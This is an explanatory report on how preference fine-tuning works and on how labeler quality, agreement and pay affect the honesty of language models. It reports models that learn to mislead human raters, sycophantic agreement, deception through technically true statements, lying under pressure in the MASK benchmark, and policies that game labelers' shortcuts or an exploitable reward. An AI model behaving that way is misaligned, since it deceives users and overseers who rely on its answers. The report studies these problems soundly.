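# Human preference labels: how labeler quality and cost affect the honesty of fine-tuned language models

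## How does a model learn from human preferences, and what counts as honesty?

Preference learning fine-tunes a language model on judgments of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. The people or AI systems that make these judgments are called labelers. Developers adopted the method because no program can score much of what they want in an answer, such as tact or usefulness, while a reader can usually tell which of two answers has more of it. The model learns whatever labelers prefer, and a labeler may prefer a false answer because it sounds right or because the developer didn't pay for the time to check it. Labelers who reliably catch false answers are expensive, so developers have to decide how much to spend on making a model honest and which labelers to use.

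### From a prompt to a preference pair

Before using preference labels, a developer trains a base model on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on this kind of training, notes that a base model continues a user's text instead of answering it. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then teaches the model to answer by imitating demonstrations, each an instruction paired with a good response.

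Suppose a user asks, "Can you see the Great Wall of China from the Moon with the naked eye?" The SFT model assigns a probability to every possible answer, so two answers sampled from it will usually differ. Answer A reads, "Yes, it is the only human structure you can see from there." Answer B reads, "No, the wall is far too narrow to make out at that distance." B is right, but a labeler with a minute for the comparison remembers hearing about the wall at school and picks A. The resulting preference pair consists of the prompt, A marked as chosen, and B marked as rejected.

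The pair doesn't record whether the labeler was sure, looked anything up, or simply liked the brisk tone of A. Pairwise comparisons may also hide how strong a preference is, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Developers use them anyway because the alternative, asking for absolute scores, is worse. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found that people had trouble giving consistent scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful for training.

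### The reward model

A preference pair covers two answers, and training needs a score for any answer the model might give. A reward model supplies it. This is usually a copy of the SFT model with a new last layer that puts out a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y. Developers fit these numbers to the labels with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores:

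P(A chosen over B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

P is the probability that a labeler picks A, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. P depends only on the difference between the two rewards. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other.

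The training loss for one pair is −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ). The loss is close to zero when the reward model scores the chosen answer far above the rejected one, and large when it scores the rejected answer far above the chosen one. After training on enough pairs, the reward model can predict which answer labelers would choose, even between answers that no labeler has seen.

The reward model predicts labelers' approval. If six labelers in ten pick the false answer about the Great Wall, the fitted difference in reward is about 0.4 in favor of that answer, the same as if they had picked it because it was true.

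### Training the policy

During this stage the language model goes by the name of policy, written π, and π(y | x) is the probability that it gives answer y to prompt x. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts the policy to make the following quantity as large as possible:

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

E is the average over prompts and the policy's answers to them. π₀ is the reference model, normally the SFT model from which training started. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to answers that the reference model would rarely produce. The KL coefficient β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*,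 give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. For a long time, the usual algorithm for this training was PPO (proximal policy optimization). Many recent recipes use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares several of the policy's latest answers to the same prompt.

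The best possible policy for this objective has an exact form:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. The optimal policy therefore multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. For example, if the reference model gives only the answers A and B, with equal probability, and A's reward is higher by 1, then at β = 1 the optimal policy gives A 73% of the time, which is how often labelers would choose it. At β = 0.5 it gives A 88% of the time, and at β = 0.1 more than 99.9%. A lower β means stronger optimization, which can turn a mild majority among labelers into near-certainty in the model.

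Rafailov and colleagues used the same exact form to get rid of the separate reward model. Solved for the reward, it says that r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x). Since Z(x) depends only on the prompt, it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one answer from the reward of another, and the difference can go straight into the Bradley-Terry formula. The result is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), here for one pair:

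−log σ( β log( π(chosen | x) / π₀(chosen | x) ) − β log( π(rejected | x) / π₀(rejected | x) ) )

Each ratio divides an answer's probability under the model being trained by its probability under the reference model. The loss falls as the chosen answer's ratio rises relative to the rejected answer's. DPO is popular largely because it needs no sampling during training and runs like ordinary classification.

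Rafailov and colleagues also show that DPO gives more weight to a pair when the policy's implied ranking contradicts the label. This is sensible when the label is correct, because training then concentrates on the pairs the model ranks wrongly. But once training has moved the policy toward true answers, a pair that marks a falsehood as chosen gets more weight than average in moving the policy back toward false ones.

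### On-policy and off-policy training

On-policy training uses answers that the policy has just produced, while off-policy training uses answers from another source, such as an earlier version of the model, a different model or a person. RLHF with PPO or GRPO is on-policy, although the reward model that scores the answers was trained on older ones. DPO in its standard form is off-policy because it trains on a fixed set of answer pairs. Rafailov and colleagues recommend drawing those pairs from the reference model so that they at least resemble what the policy would write.

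The choice between off-policy and on-policy training affects honesty. An off-policy pair may teach a model to avoid a falsehood it would never have produced, while leaving the falsehoods it does produce uncorrected. On-policy training addresses the model's own falsehoods, but the policy keeps changing and eventually writes answers unlike any the labelers judged. Ziegler and colleagues saw this when they trained policies to summarize online posts. One policy's reward model kept receiving fresh labels on that policy's latest output, while the other's was trained only on labels for the original model's output. Labelers preferred the policy with fresh labels 71% of the time, and the other policy often wrote inaccurate summaries. On simple style tasks, the fresh labels made no difference.

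*Rufus-Air* (2026) describes an open training recipe that uses on-policy GRPO instead of DPO, so that the reward is applied to the policy's own answers. The recipe puts this stage last to limit how long the policy trains on a reward that is easy to game.

### Honesty, accuracy and related terms

A model is honest when it does not assert what it internally represents as false and does not mislead its reader. It is accurate when its answers are right. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) separates the two by what a statement is checked against, which is the world for truthfulness and the system's belief for honesty. The question about the Great Wall illustrates these terms and three related ones.

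| Term | What one compares | Example answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The answer with the facts | "No, the wall is too narrow to see from the Moon." |
| Honesty | The answer with what the model represents as true | "Yes, you can see it," from a model that answers yes however one asks. The answer is honest and inaccurate. |
| Calibration | Stated confidence with the share of right answers | "No, and I am about 90% sure," from a model that is right nine times in ten when it states this confidence. |
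| Deception | The belief the answer is apt to produce with what the model represents as true | "Astronauts have photographed the wall from space," from a model that represents the right answer as no. The sentence is true and leaves the reader with a false belief. |
| Sycophancy | The answer with the user's claim | "Yes, you're right," to a user who is sure that the wall is visible, from a model that answers no when the user offers no opinion. |

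The example for honesty is the kind of case that *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) treats as an honest mistake. The speaker faithfully reports its view, but the view is wrong because the speaker lacks information or has a faulty picture of the world.

Sources define dishonesty differently. *Position* (2026), an argument about which human traits AI should copy, counts as dishonest answers that are strategically incomplete or that distort the model's confidence to win approval. Anthropic's constitution for its AI model Claude, reproduced in part in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), describes deception as an attempt to create false beliefs that the other person has not consented to and would not consent to. Both definitions cover the remark about the astronauts, which a test for false statements alone would miss.

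Sycophancy and dishonesty overlap but are not the same. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) define sycophancy as affirming a user's stated or implied stance even when this conflicts with the facts or with sound judgment. They exclude errors that the model would make even if the user signaled no stance. Showing that a sycophantic answer is also dishonest requires knowing what the model would otherwise have said. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) describes a simple way to find out. The researchers ask for the integral of x², and the model chooses option A. When they ask again and add that the user thinks the answer is D, the model says it believes the best answer is D.

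Honesty is hard to measure mainly because it depends on what the model believes. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) measured truthfulness instead because they could not infer the beliefs of the model, which they called a big black box. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) holds that honesty has no operational definition when researchers cannot tell what a model assesses to be true.

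*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs. The researchers ask the model a factual question several times in neutral terms and count the answer as its belief only if the responses agree. They then raise the same fact where the truth is inconvenient, such as in a request for a press statement. A response that contradicts the belief counts as a lie, but a refusal or an evasive answer does not. Of the 30 models tested, all from early 2025 or before, none was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, training compute correlated strongly with accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.87) and negatively with honesty (−0.60). Developers have since replaced these models, and the prompts were designed to elicit lies, so the percentages are a poor guide to everyday use today. The difference between the two correlations is the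 more durable finding, because it means that higher accuracy is not evidence of greater honesty.

Evans and colleagues warn of "strategic delusion", in which a system that gains by saying false things, and is checked only for honesty, has an incentive to believe them. Preference labels could have a similar effect. If labelers kept rewarding the myth about the Great Wall, a model might end up affirming it however the question was phrased, and a test like the one Ren and colleagues built would then rate it honest. Bad labels can thus make a model sincerely wrong or make it say what it represents as false, and telling these apart requires measuring both accuracy and honesty.

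### Three different rewards

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three things people may mean when they say that RLHF "rewards" good answers.

The oracle reward is what the developer really wants, such as a correct answer. Measuring it typically takes experts with no time limit, often several per question, which is too expensive for large-scale training. A judgment of this quality, from careful experts or a reliable automatic check, is called a gold label. The human reward is the approval an answer gets in practice, usually from one person in a hurry. That person misses subtle errors, and an assertive, flattering or long answer can sway them. The proxy reward is the number that training actually increases. Having people judge every answer would also be too expensive, so this number comes from a reward model, which imitates human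 judgments and inherits their weaknesses.

In the programming task of Wen and colleagues, the oracle reward required a program to pass all of its unit tests, while the proxy reward required it to pass only the two simplest. Students gave the human reward after spending at most ten minutes on the program. In the Great Wall example, the oracle reward is higher for B, but the labeler who remembers school prefers A. The reward model may give high scores to any brisk claim about a famous monument, even on prompts that no labeler saw.

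Paying for better labelers, or giving the same labelers more time, brings the human reward closer to the oracle reward. But the reward model can still misjudge answers that no labeler saw, and optimization will push the language model toward those answers. Wen and colleagues found that human approval rose with RLHF while correctness hardly changed.

Their oracle reward is for correctness. Labelers compare texts and cannot see what the model represents as true. Preference training can therefore favor honesty only to the extent that honest answers look better to labelers than dishonest ones.

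### Random and systematic label error

Wrong labels do more harm when they err in the same direction. Random label errors fall either way, as when a tired labeler clicks the wrong button, and they cancel out as labels accumulate. When most labelers have heard the same myth, their mistakes lean one way, which is called systematic label error, and collecting more labels of the same kind reinforces the mistake.

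Early work treated labeling errors as random. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers uniformly at random, however large the difference in quality, so a labeler who is otherwise always right would pick the better option 95% of the time. These errors slightly shrink the gap that the reward model learns but leave the order right, and more labels make that order more certain. But if 60% of labelers prefer a false answer because it sounds confident, another thousand labels from the same population estimate that 60% more precisely and make the reward model more likely to rank the false answer higher.

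The Bradley-Terry formula cannot separate random labeler error from systematic error. It treats the labeler as a noisy judge of some underlying reward, and any consistent bias in the labels as part of that reward. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, makes the same assumption without knowing the labelers' systematic bias, and acknowledges that this could lead to poor inference. The best use of a labeling budget depends on the type of error, because buying more cheap labels helps with random error but correcting systematic error requires different labels.

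### How the method developed, and where it stands

Christiano and colleagues worked with Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors with no special expertise watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, taking three to five seconds per decision. Most tasks needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. Labeler quality was of little concern because anyone can see whether a simulated figure has done a backflip.

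Ziegler and colleagues warned that their language models had an incentive to exploit quirks of the labeling process. They had fine-tuned GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, where they worked. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to change its style. For summaries they used 60,000, and the resulting models were what they called "smart copiers", which mostly copied whole sentences from the source. One explanation they offer is that copying is an easy way to be accurate. Another is that some labelers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy, and the model learned to pass that test.

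Ouyang and colleagues developed the method into a general procedure with InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations and ranked between four and nine answers per prompt. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs from one reading of the prompt, so the developer gets far more data for the money. Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks such as summarizing, the InstructGPT models also made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). This is good evidence of improved accuracy, but not direct evidence about honesty, which the researchers had decided not to measure. They told labelers to put helpfulness first when labeling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

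Preference learning has since become one stage among several. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the change. By 2024, open recipes such as Tülu 3 used SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether the answer is right. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek made large-scale RLVR central to training its R1 model. As of 2026, several leading developers train many specialist models and merge them into one.

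The purpose of the preference stage has shifted too. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open model, describes it as a way to make a model more capable by contrasting better and worse answers, beyond aligning it with what people like. On the Interconnects podcast episode *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Timbers says that DPO is disappearing from the leading recipes and that preferences now enter through the reward in reinforcement learning. The leading companies publish little about their labels, so Lambert, the host, can only guess that some human preference data remain in use but that synthetic data play a much bigger role. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, a study from FAR.AI, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) also describe preference learning as "a smaller slice of post-training" as RLVR grows.

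Preference training can make up a smaller share of training without having a smaller effect on honesty. RLVR works where a program can check the answer, as with arithmetic or code, but no program can tell whether advice leaves its reader with a false impression. A later RLVR stage also doesn't necessarily undo the effects of preference training. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that sycophantic agreement in a version of OLMo 3 more than doubled after DPO and persisted through RLVR. Developers also reuse preference judgments more widely than they used to. The recipe in *Rufus-Air* takes its reward from an openly available reward model and involves no newly collected human labels, so any systematic error in the judgments behind that reward model can pass to the new policy.

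## Who labels preference data, and how far do they agree?

Preference labels come from four main groups. Crowdworkers do short tasks on an online platform. Contractors work for a developer or a labeling company over a longer period and get some training. Domain experts, such as programmers or doctors, judge answers that a layperson can't check. Users vote on answers to their own questions, usually without instructions.

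Screening and training vary even among paid labelers. Ziegler and colleagues sent the labeling company Scale AI written instructions and about 100 comparisons they had judged themselves. Ouyang and colleagues screened candidates with a test, wrote detailed instructions for each task, and answered questions in a shared chat room. For *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, 50 people with university degrees took a qualifying test of easy comparisons, and the researchers kept 16.

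### Three labeling protocols

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model that offered two replies at each turn. Workers on the helpfulness task chose the more helpful and honest reply. Other workers tried to provoke the model into bad behavior and chose the more harmful reply. The researchers mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, so each worker could weigh a factual error against a friendly manner differently.

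Bai and colleagues told workers that "lying isn't helpful", but they explain in a footnote that they did not focus on honesty because techniques other than pure human feedback might train it more efficiently and effectively. Elsewhere they point out that many sources of truth don't rely on human judgment. Their larger models still improved on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. This is evidence of better accuracy, but not direct evidence of greater honesty.

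Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors do the labeling. A visitor types any question, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one or for a tie. The site names the models only after the vote. Visitors know better than any contractor what they wanted from the answer, but many ask because they don't know the facts, so they are poorly placed to notice a false answer.

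Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta, addresses a different problem, which is that labelers can only choose among the answers they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied far more than the output of 21 language models. If a user writes about a loss, for example, some people want a reply that affirms their faith and others want a secular one, but a model may offer four secular replies. The researchers therefore prompted one model to write four answers representing diverse values, which raised the share of answer sets with at least one traditional reply from 15% to 60%.

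The resulting dataset holds 233,319 comparisons. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 answer sets, so a developer can tell a divided population from a single careless labeler. Labelers explained 44% of their labels in writing, so a developer can sometimes see whether they chose an answer for its facts or its tone. Missing options are a concern for honesty too, because if both answers repeat the myth about the Great Wall, even a perfect labeler can't teach the model the truth.

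### How researchers measure agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of comparisons in which two people choose the same answer. It depends heavily on how often they would match by luck. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is the rate at which two labelers would match if each chose at random but kept to their usual mix of answers. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Raw agreement and κ can differ sharply. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of when a chatbot should apply a user's remembered preferences, two people checked 200 pairs of test items. One accepted all of them and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, yet κ was 0, because two people who accept nearly everything would match that often by chance. Their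 agreement therefore doesn't show whether they would reject the same bad item.

Preference labels rarely have this problem, since either answer in a pair can be the better one. But chance agreement still affects comparisons between studies that give labelers different numbers of options. The table lists published agreement rates, and its last column gives κ for each, assuming that labelers who guess choose every option equally often.

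| Source | Who is compared | Options | Raw agreement | Corrected for luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Researchers with each other | 4 | about 60% | 0.47 |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Researchers with labelers, on summaries | 4 | 46% | 0.28 |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Researchers with labelers, on sentiment | 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Labelers who produced training data | 2 | 72.6% | 0.45 |
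| Ouyang and colleagues | Labelers who produced none | 2 | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Bai and colleagues | Researchers with crowdworkers | 2 | about 63% | 0.26 |

Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another 60% of the time, and Ouyang and colleagues reported 72.6% agreement, but the two rates are nearly equal after the correction. Even people who designed the task and were trying to be consistent often disagreed, particularly when the answers were similar. Such close comparisons are common in preference training because both answers usually come from the same model. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports agreement rates from about 65%, for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons, to about 85%.

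Close contact between researchers and labelers seems to improve agreement. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that labelers in the summarization study, who received detailed instructions and regular feedback, reached 77% agreement with the researchers. Bai and colleagues, who left more to their workers' interpretation, reached 63%, although summaries are also a narrower task than open conversation. Ouyang and colleagues selected labelers partly for agreeing with the researchers, but those labelers agreed with one another slightly less than labelers who had not taken the screening test.

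More recent figures are no higher. The labelers of *HREF* agreed between 59.5% and 74.3% of the time, depending on the type of task. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines whether labelers agree with themselves. In PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot answers, the median labeler gave conflicting scores, at least 15 points apart, on more than half of the pairs with similar prompts. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, the median labeler did so on about a third. Some of these differences may be reasonable because the prompts weren't identical, but labelers this inconsistent can't be expected to agree reliably with anyone else.

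### Why agreement doesn't show that labels are true

Suppose two labelers each independently choose the true answer with probability p. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is p² + (1 − p)². If p is 84%, they agree 73% of the time, which is close to what Ouyang and colleagues found. They would agree equally often if p were 16%, so the agreement rate alone can't be used to tell whether labelers are usually right or usually wrong.

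If 90% of labelers believe the myth about the Great Wall, two labelers will agree on that question 82% of the time, more than in any row of the table. Majority voting among three labelers raises the error rate on that question from 90% to 97%. Voting helps when errors are random. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

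Low agreement doesn't prove that the labels are bad either. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews research showing that disagreement can come from ambiguous wording, subjective interpretation or differing values. Whether a reply to a grieving person should mention faith has no single right answer, unlike the question about the wall, so a developer who discards the minority's labels as noise discards a legitimate view. Low agreement is therefore most useful as a warning of careless work or unclear instructions, and developers need gold labels to find out whether labels are true.

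### Where labeling errors come from

The most obvious cause is missing knowledge, as with the labeler who remembered the Great Wall myth from school. Labelers can't fix this by paying more attention, and adding a second labeler who was taught the same myth doesn't help either.

Labelers' judgments also change over time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists fatigue among the influences on human judgments and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to guard against drift. Random lapses from tiredness would mostly cancel out, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that some changes would not. They hypothesize that labelers who work under prolonged strain come to favor answers that offer immediate, unconditional validation.

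If a fraction f of labels comes from people in a changed state, and that state raises the probability of choosing a certain kind of answer by δ, the average probability rises by f · δ. With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, an even split between two answers becomes 53 to 47. Shared working conditions also reduce the information a workforce provides. If 1,000 labelers work in groups of 200, and judgments within each group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent labelers. Agreement checks would not detect the problem, because labelers under the same conditions would shift together.

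All of these numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data on preference labelers, and most of the public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling. A company that keeps timestamps and labeler identities could test their hypothesis, which predicts that a person's choices on distressing prompts will drift as they see more such material. If choices stay stable once the company accounts for topic, model version and changes in instructions, the hypothesis loses support.

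Some labelers may misreport on purpose. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) analyzes a game in which each labeler reports how likely one answer is to be the better one, and the developer averages the reports. A labeler who thinks 70% is right but expects the others to say 40% can pull the average closer to 70% by reporting 100%. Hao and Duan propose reducing a labeler's weight in proportion to the squared error of past reports. A labeler who believes the probability is q and reports s expects a squared error of (s − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when s equals q. Labelers who want to keep their influence therefore do best by reporting what they believe.

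The evidence for this scheme is a set of proofs and a simulation with invented labelers, so it doesn't show how often real labelers misreport. The scheme also needs an outcome to score each report against, and Hao and Duan use customers' experience. If customers like a flattering falsehood, the scheme gives more weight to labelers who predicted that they would. There is some evidence that real people adjust their labels. Studies reviewed in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) found that people who believe their answers will shape a learning system sometimes override their own judgment to instill norms they consider desirable.

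A labeler can also paste both answers into a chatbot and submit its choice. If several labelers use the same chatbot, their agreement may even rise. The developer has paid for human judgment but gets the chatbot's, including its biases, which can be quite arbitrary. *CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o tended to prefer whichever answer came later, while the study's human labelers had no significant preference for either position. Showing some pairs a second time in reverse order would help a developer detect labels that came from a chatbot.

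### Quality control step by step

Wen, Lou and colleagues built a Chinese preference dataset and a benchmark for reward models, which they call Cheems. They employed 29 full-time labelers with bachelor's degrees, who could use any tools they needed to check facts. Each completed about 40 comparisons of three answers in an eight-hour day, or one every 12 minutes. Labelers scored answers for harmlessness, truthfulness and helpfulness, and broke ties by overall preference. Their work then went through several checks:

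1. An assignment system sends each prompt to labelers with relevant expertise and a suitable record.
2. Two labelers judge it without seeing each other's work, and must reach 90% agreement.
3. Where they differ, they discuss the case and settle it by the written guidelines instead of personal taste. Cases they can't settle go to the team that delivers the data, then to the operations team, and finally to the algorithm's developers.
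4. The delivery team rechecks 30% of the labels, and the operations team independently rechecks another 30%. These reviews are only single-blind because experienced reviewers are scarce.
5. To catch reviewers who approve everything, the teams plant items with agreed answers among the review tasks. Researchers validate the final results, and any later stage can reject labels that an earlier one approved.

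The time allowed for checking facts helps labelers who lack knowledge, while the blind second judgment and the planted items catch carelessness. But discussion makes labelers follow the guidelines more closely, even when the guidelines don't favor the truth. For example, the Cheems harmlessness rules require answers to adhere to "core socialist values". On a political question, two labelers may agree on an answer because it meets that rule, even if the other answer is more truthful.

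Different labelers compared overlapping groups of three answers to the same prompt, and their choices sometimes formed a circle, with A above B, B above C, and C above A. An algorithm resolved each circle by treating its answers as equally good. The conflict ratio, which measures how far the original judgments departed from the final rankings, was 20% on public prompts and 22% on instructions from real users. For GPT-4o, the ratios were 26% and 32%.

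A reward model trained on the human labels predicted the benchmark's preferences 85% of the time on public prompts, compared with 78% for one trained on almost nine times as many labels from GPT-4o. But the humans who labeled the training data followed the same protocol as those who labeled the benchmark. The result therefore shows that the reward model learned to predict labelers who follow that protocol, and is weaker evidence that it learned to favor true answers. For much the same reason, Ziegler and colleagues had called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same labelers who trained it.

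### Can instructions change what labelers prefer?

In experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, subjects learned a simple game in which a vehicle crosses a grid, losing a point per move and gaining points for coins and for reaching a goal. They then chose between pairs of short paths. Subjects could judge a path by the points it collected or by how far its moves fell short of the best available ones. These standards can conflict. For example, winning the lottery is a better outcome than losing, but buying the ticket was still a poor decision.

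The researchers taught one group to calculate points and another to calculate the shortfall, while a control group got no such training. Each group had ten subjects, who judged 50 pairs. Both kinds of training significantly shifted choices toward the standard taught. When other subjects learned a standard in this game and then moved to a new one, only the lesson about points carried over. The researchers suspect fatigue is why the shortfall lesson did not, since subjects who had to calculate shortfall reported more trouble focusing.

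Changing only the question had a smaller effect. With nine subjects per group, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" produced a small but significant shift toward judging by points. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random outcomes, a question meant to promote one standard significantly moved subjects toward another. It therefore makes sense for developers to test their wording before collecting labels at scale. More consistent labels weren't always more useful. In the original game, training subjects to count points led to comparatively poor results when the researchers learned a reward from the subjects' choices.

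These were small experiments with paths on a grid. They make it plausible that asking labelers which answer is more accurate, instead of which they prefer, would change the labels, but none of them used text. Every subject also learned the rules of the game beforehand, so they all had the information they needed to apply the standard. A labeler who believes the Great Wall is visible from the Moon may well choose the false answer whichever question is asked.

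## What does a label cost, and how does cost limit oversight?

A labeler who believes the Great Wall is visible from the Moon could find out otherwise in a minute or two, but the developer has to pay for those minutes. Many developers hire labelers through an agency, which adds its own charge:

price per label = hourly pay × hours per comparison × agency markup

The price of a label depends on how long it takes to produce as well as on hourly pay. Excluding the markup, a label costs $0.50 whether it comes from a doctor on $120 an hour who looks at two answers for 15 seconds or from someone on $15 an hour who spends two minutes on the same answers.

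### The price of a preference pair

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at the company Skywork AI describe in unusual detail the labeling costs of a large preference dataset they built for training reward models. They estimate that each pair labeled by a person cost $0.10 to $0.70, and report that each took 10 seconds to five minutes to label. Fewer than 20 trained labelers produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. That comes to roughly 100,000 labels, which would cost $70,000 at the top price. Some of the researchers labeled pairs themselves without pay, so the estimate may understate what the work would cost on the open market.

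These prices covered checking the responses as well as judging them. Labelers had to use a search engine when a comparison depended on facts, and had to have an AI model run any code. They could also consult AI models on other questions, but remained responsible for the final judgment.

The researchers kept the work affordable partly by choosing what to label. They gave priority to objective, uncontroversial pairs, had AI models check many of those answers in advance, and discarded pairs that labelers couldn't decide. For prompts that needed a domain expert, they considered AI models with search and other tools the only practical option short of paying for expensive expert services. The range of $0.10 to $0.70 is therefore the price of comparisons that a trained generalist can settle in five minutes, and those that only a doctor or a lawyer can settle cost more.

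### What labelers earn

Mercor recruits people to train and test models for AI developers. Its *AI Trainer Salary* gives the average pay for an AI trainer in the United States as $31 an hour as of early 2026, an estimate compiled from job sites. Entry-level work, which includes general ranking of AI answers, pays $12 to $25. Work that needs some subject knowledge pays $25 to $53, and credentialed experts earn $75 to $200 or more. These averages depend heavily on the job title. In June 2026, ZipRecruiter's average was $40.50 in *Ai Training Expert Jobs (NOW HIRING)* and $27.04 in *Professional Ai Trainer*.

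Mercor's own contractors earn far more, according to Mercor. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) found an average of $86 an hour on the company's website. By September, the Swedish business site Dagens PS was reporting an average of $111 from Mercor's page for experts, and about $125 based on what Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told the magazine Fast Company. Mercor has a reason to quote high averages because it recruits by advertising high pay, but its job listings are in the same range. Mercor's *Medical Expert* offers physicians with at least two years of practice $130 to $180 an hour, and its *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* offers well-educated generalists $50 to $60. The highest rate in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), from October, is for civil rights attorneys.

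Rates for similar expertise differ widely between platforms. On December 4, 2026, *The AI Training Rate Card*, a comparison by the job board AITraining.jobs, showed advertised US rates for work in law, medicine and finance ranging from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another. Workers may also receive less than the advertised rate. Dagens PS mentions a company that promised Swedish-speaking labelers at least €26 an hour, and LinkedIn posts in which workers described pay as low as €3.

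The developer pays more than the labeler earns. The investment research firm Sacra estimates that Mercor pays contractors 60% to 70% of its gross revenue. At that ratio, an expert who earns $111 an hour costs the developer about $160 to $185.

The following table converts hourly pay into the price of one label, before any markup, for judgments that take one minute and 12 minutes. Labelers for the Chinese Cheems dataset took 12 minutes on each set of three answers.

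| Labeler | Hourly pay | One minute | 12 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry-level AI trainer | $12–$25 | $0.20–$0.42 | $2.40–$5.00 |
| Average AI trainer | $31 | $0.52 | $6.20 |
| Average Mercor expert | $111 | $1.85 | $22.20 |
| Physician | $130–$180 | $2.17–$3.00 | $26–$36 |
| Civil rights attorney | $400 | $6.67 | $80 |

Using an average expert instead of an average trainer makes a label about 3.6 times as expensive, and spending 12 minutes on it instead of one makes it 12 times as expensive. Over much of this range, time therefore affects the cost more than credentials do. Doing both makes a label about 43 times as expensive.

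The supply of expert work also limits oversight. Foody says that AI developers want three to four times as much of it as Mercor can supply. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times story, the company pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That is about $133 each a day, or a little over an hour's work at $111 an hour. Experts with other jobs may not be able to work many more hours.

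### Time limits and withheld pay

Labels cost more the longer they take, so the simplest way to make them cheaper is to allow less time for each. The news site Bianet interviewed a communications specialist, identified as Victoria, who had worked for a leading AI lab through a talent broker. Soon after she started, the client drastically cut the time allowed per task, and contractors received no pay for tasks that ran over the limit. The project's workforce tripled, so people competed for tasks and waited unpaid for new ones. Victoria went from billing 20 hours a week to three hours in her last two weeks. Team leaders rarely answered questions about changes to the guidelines.

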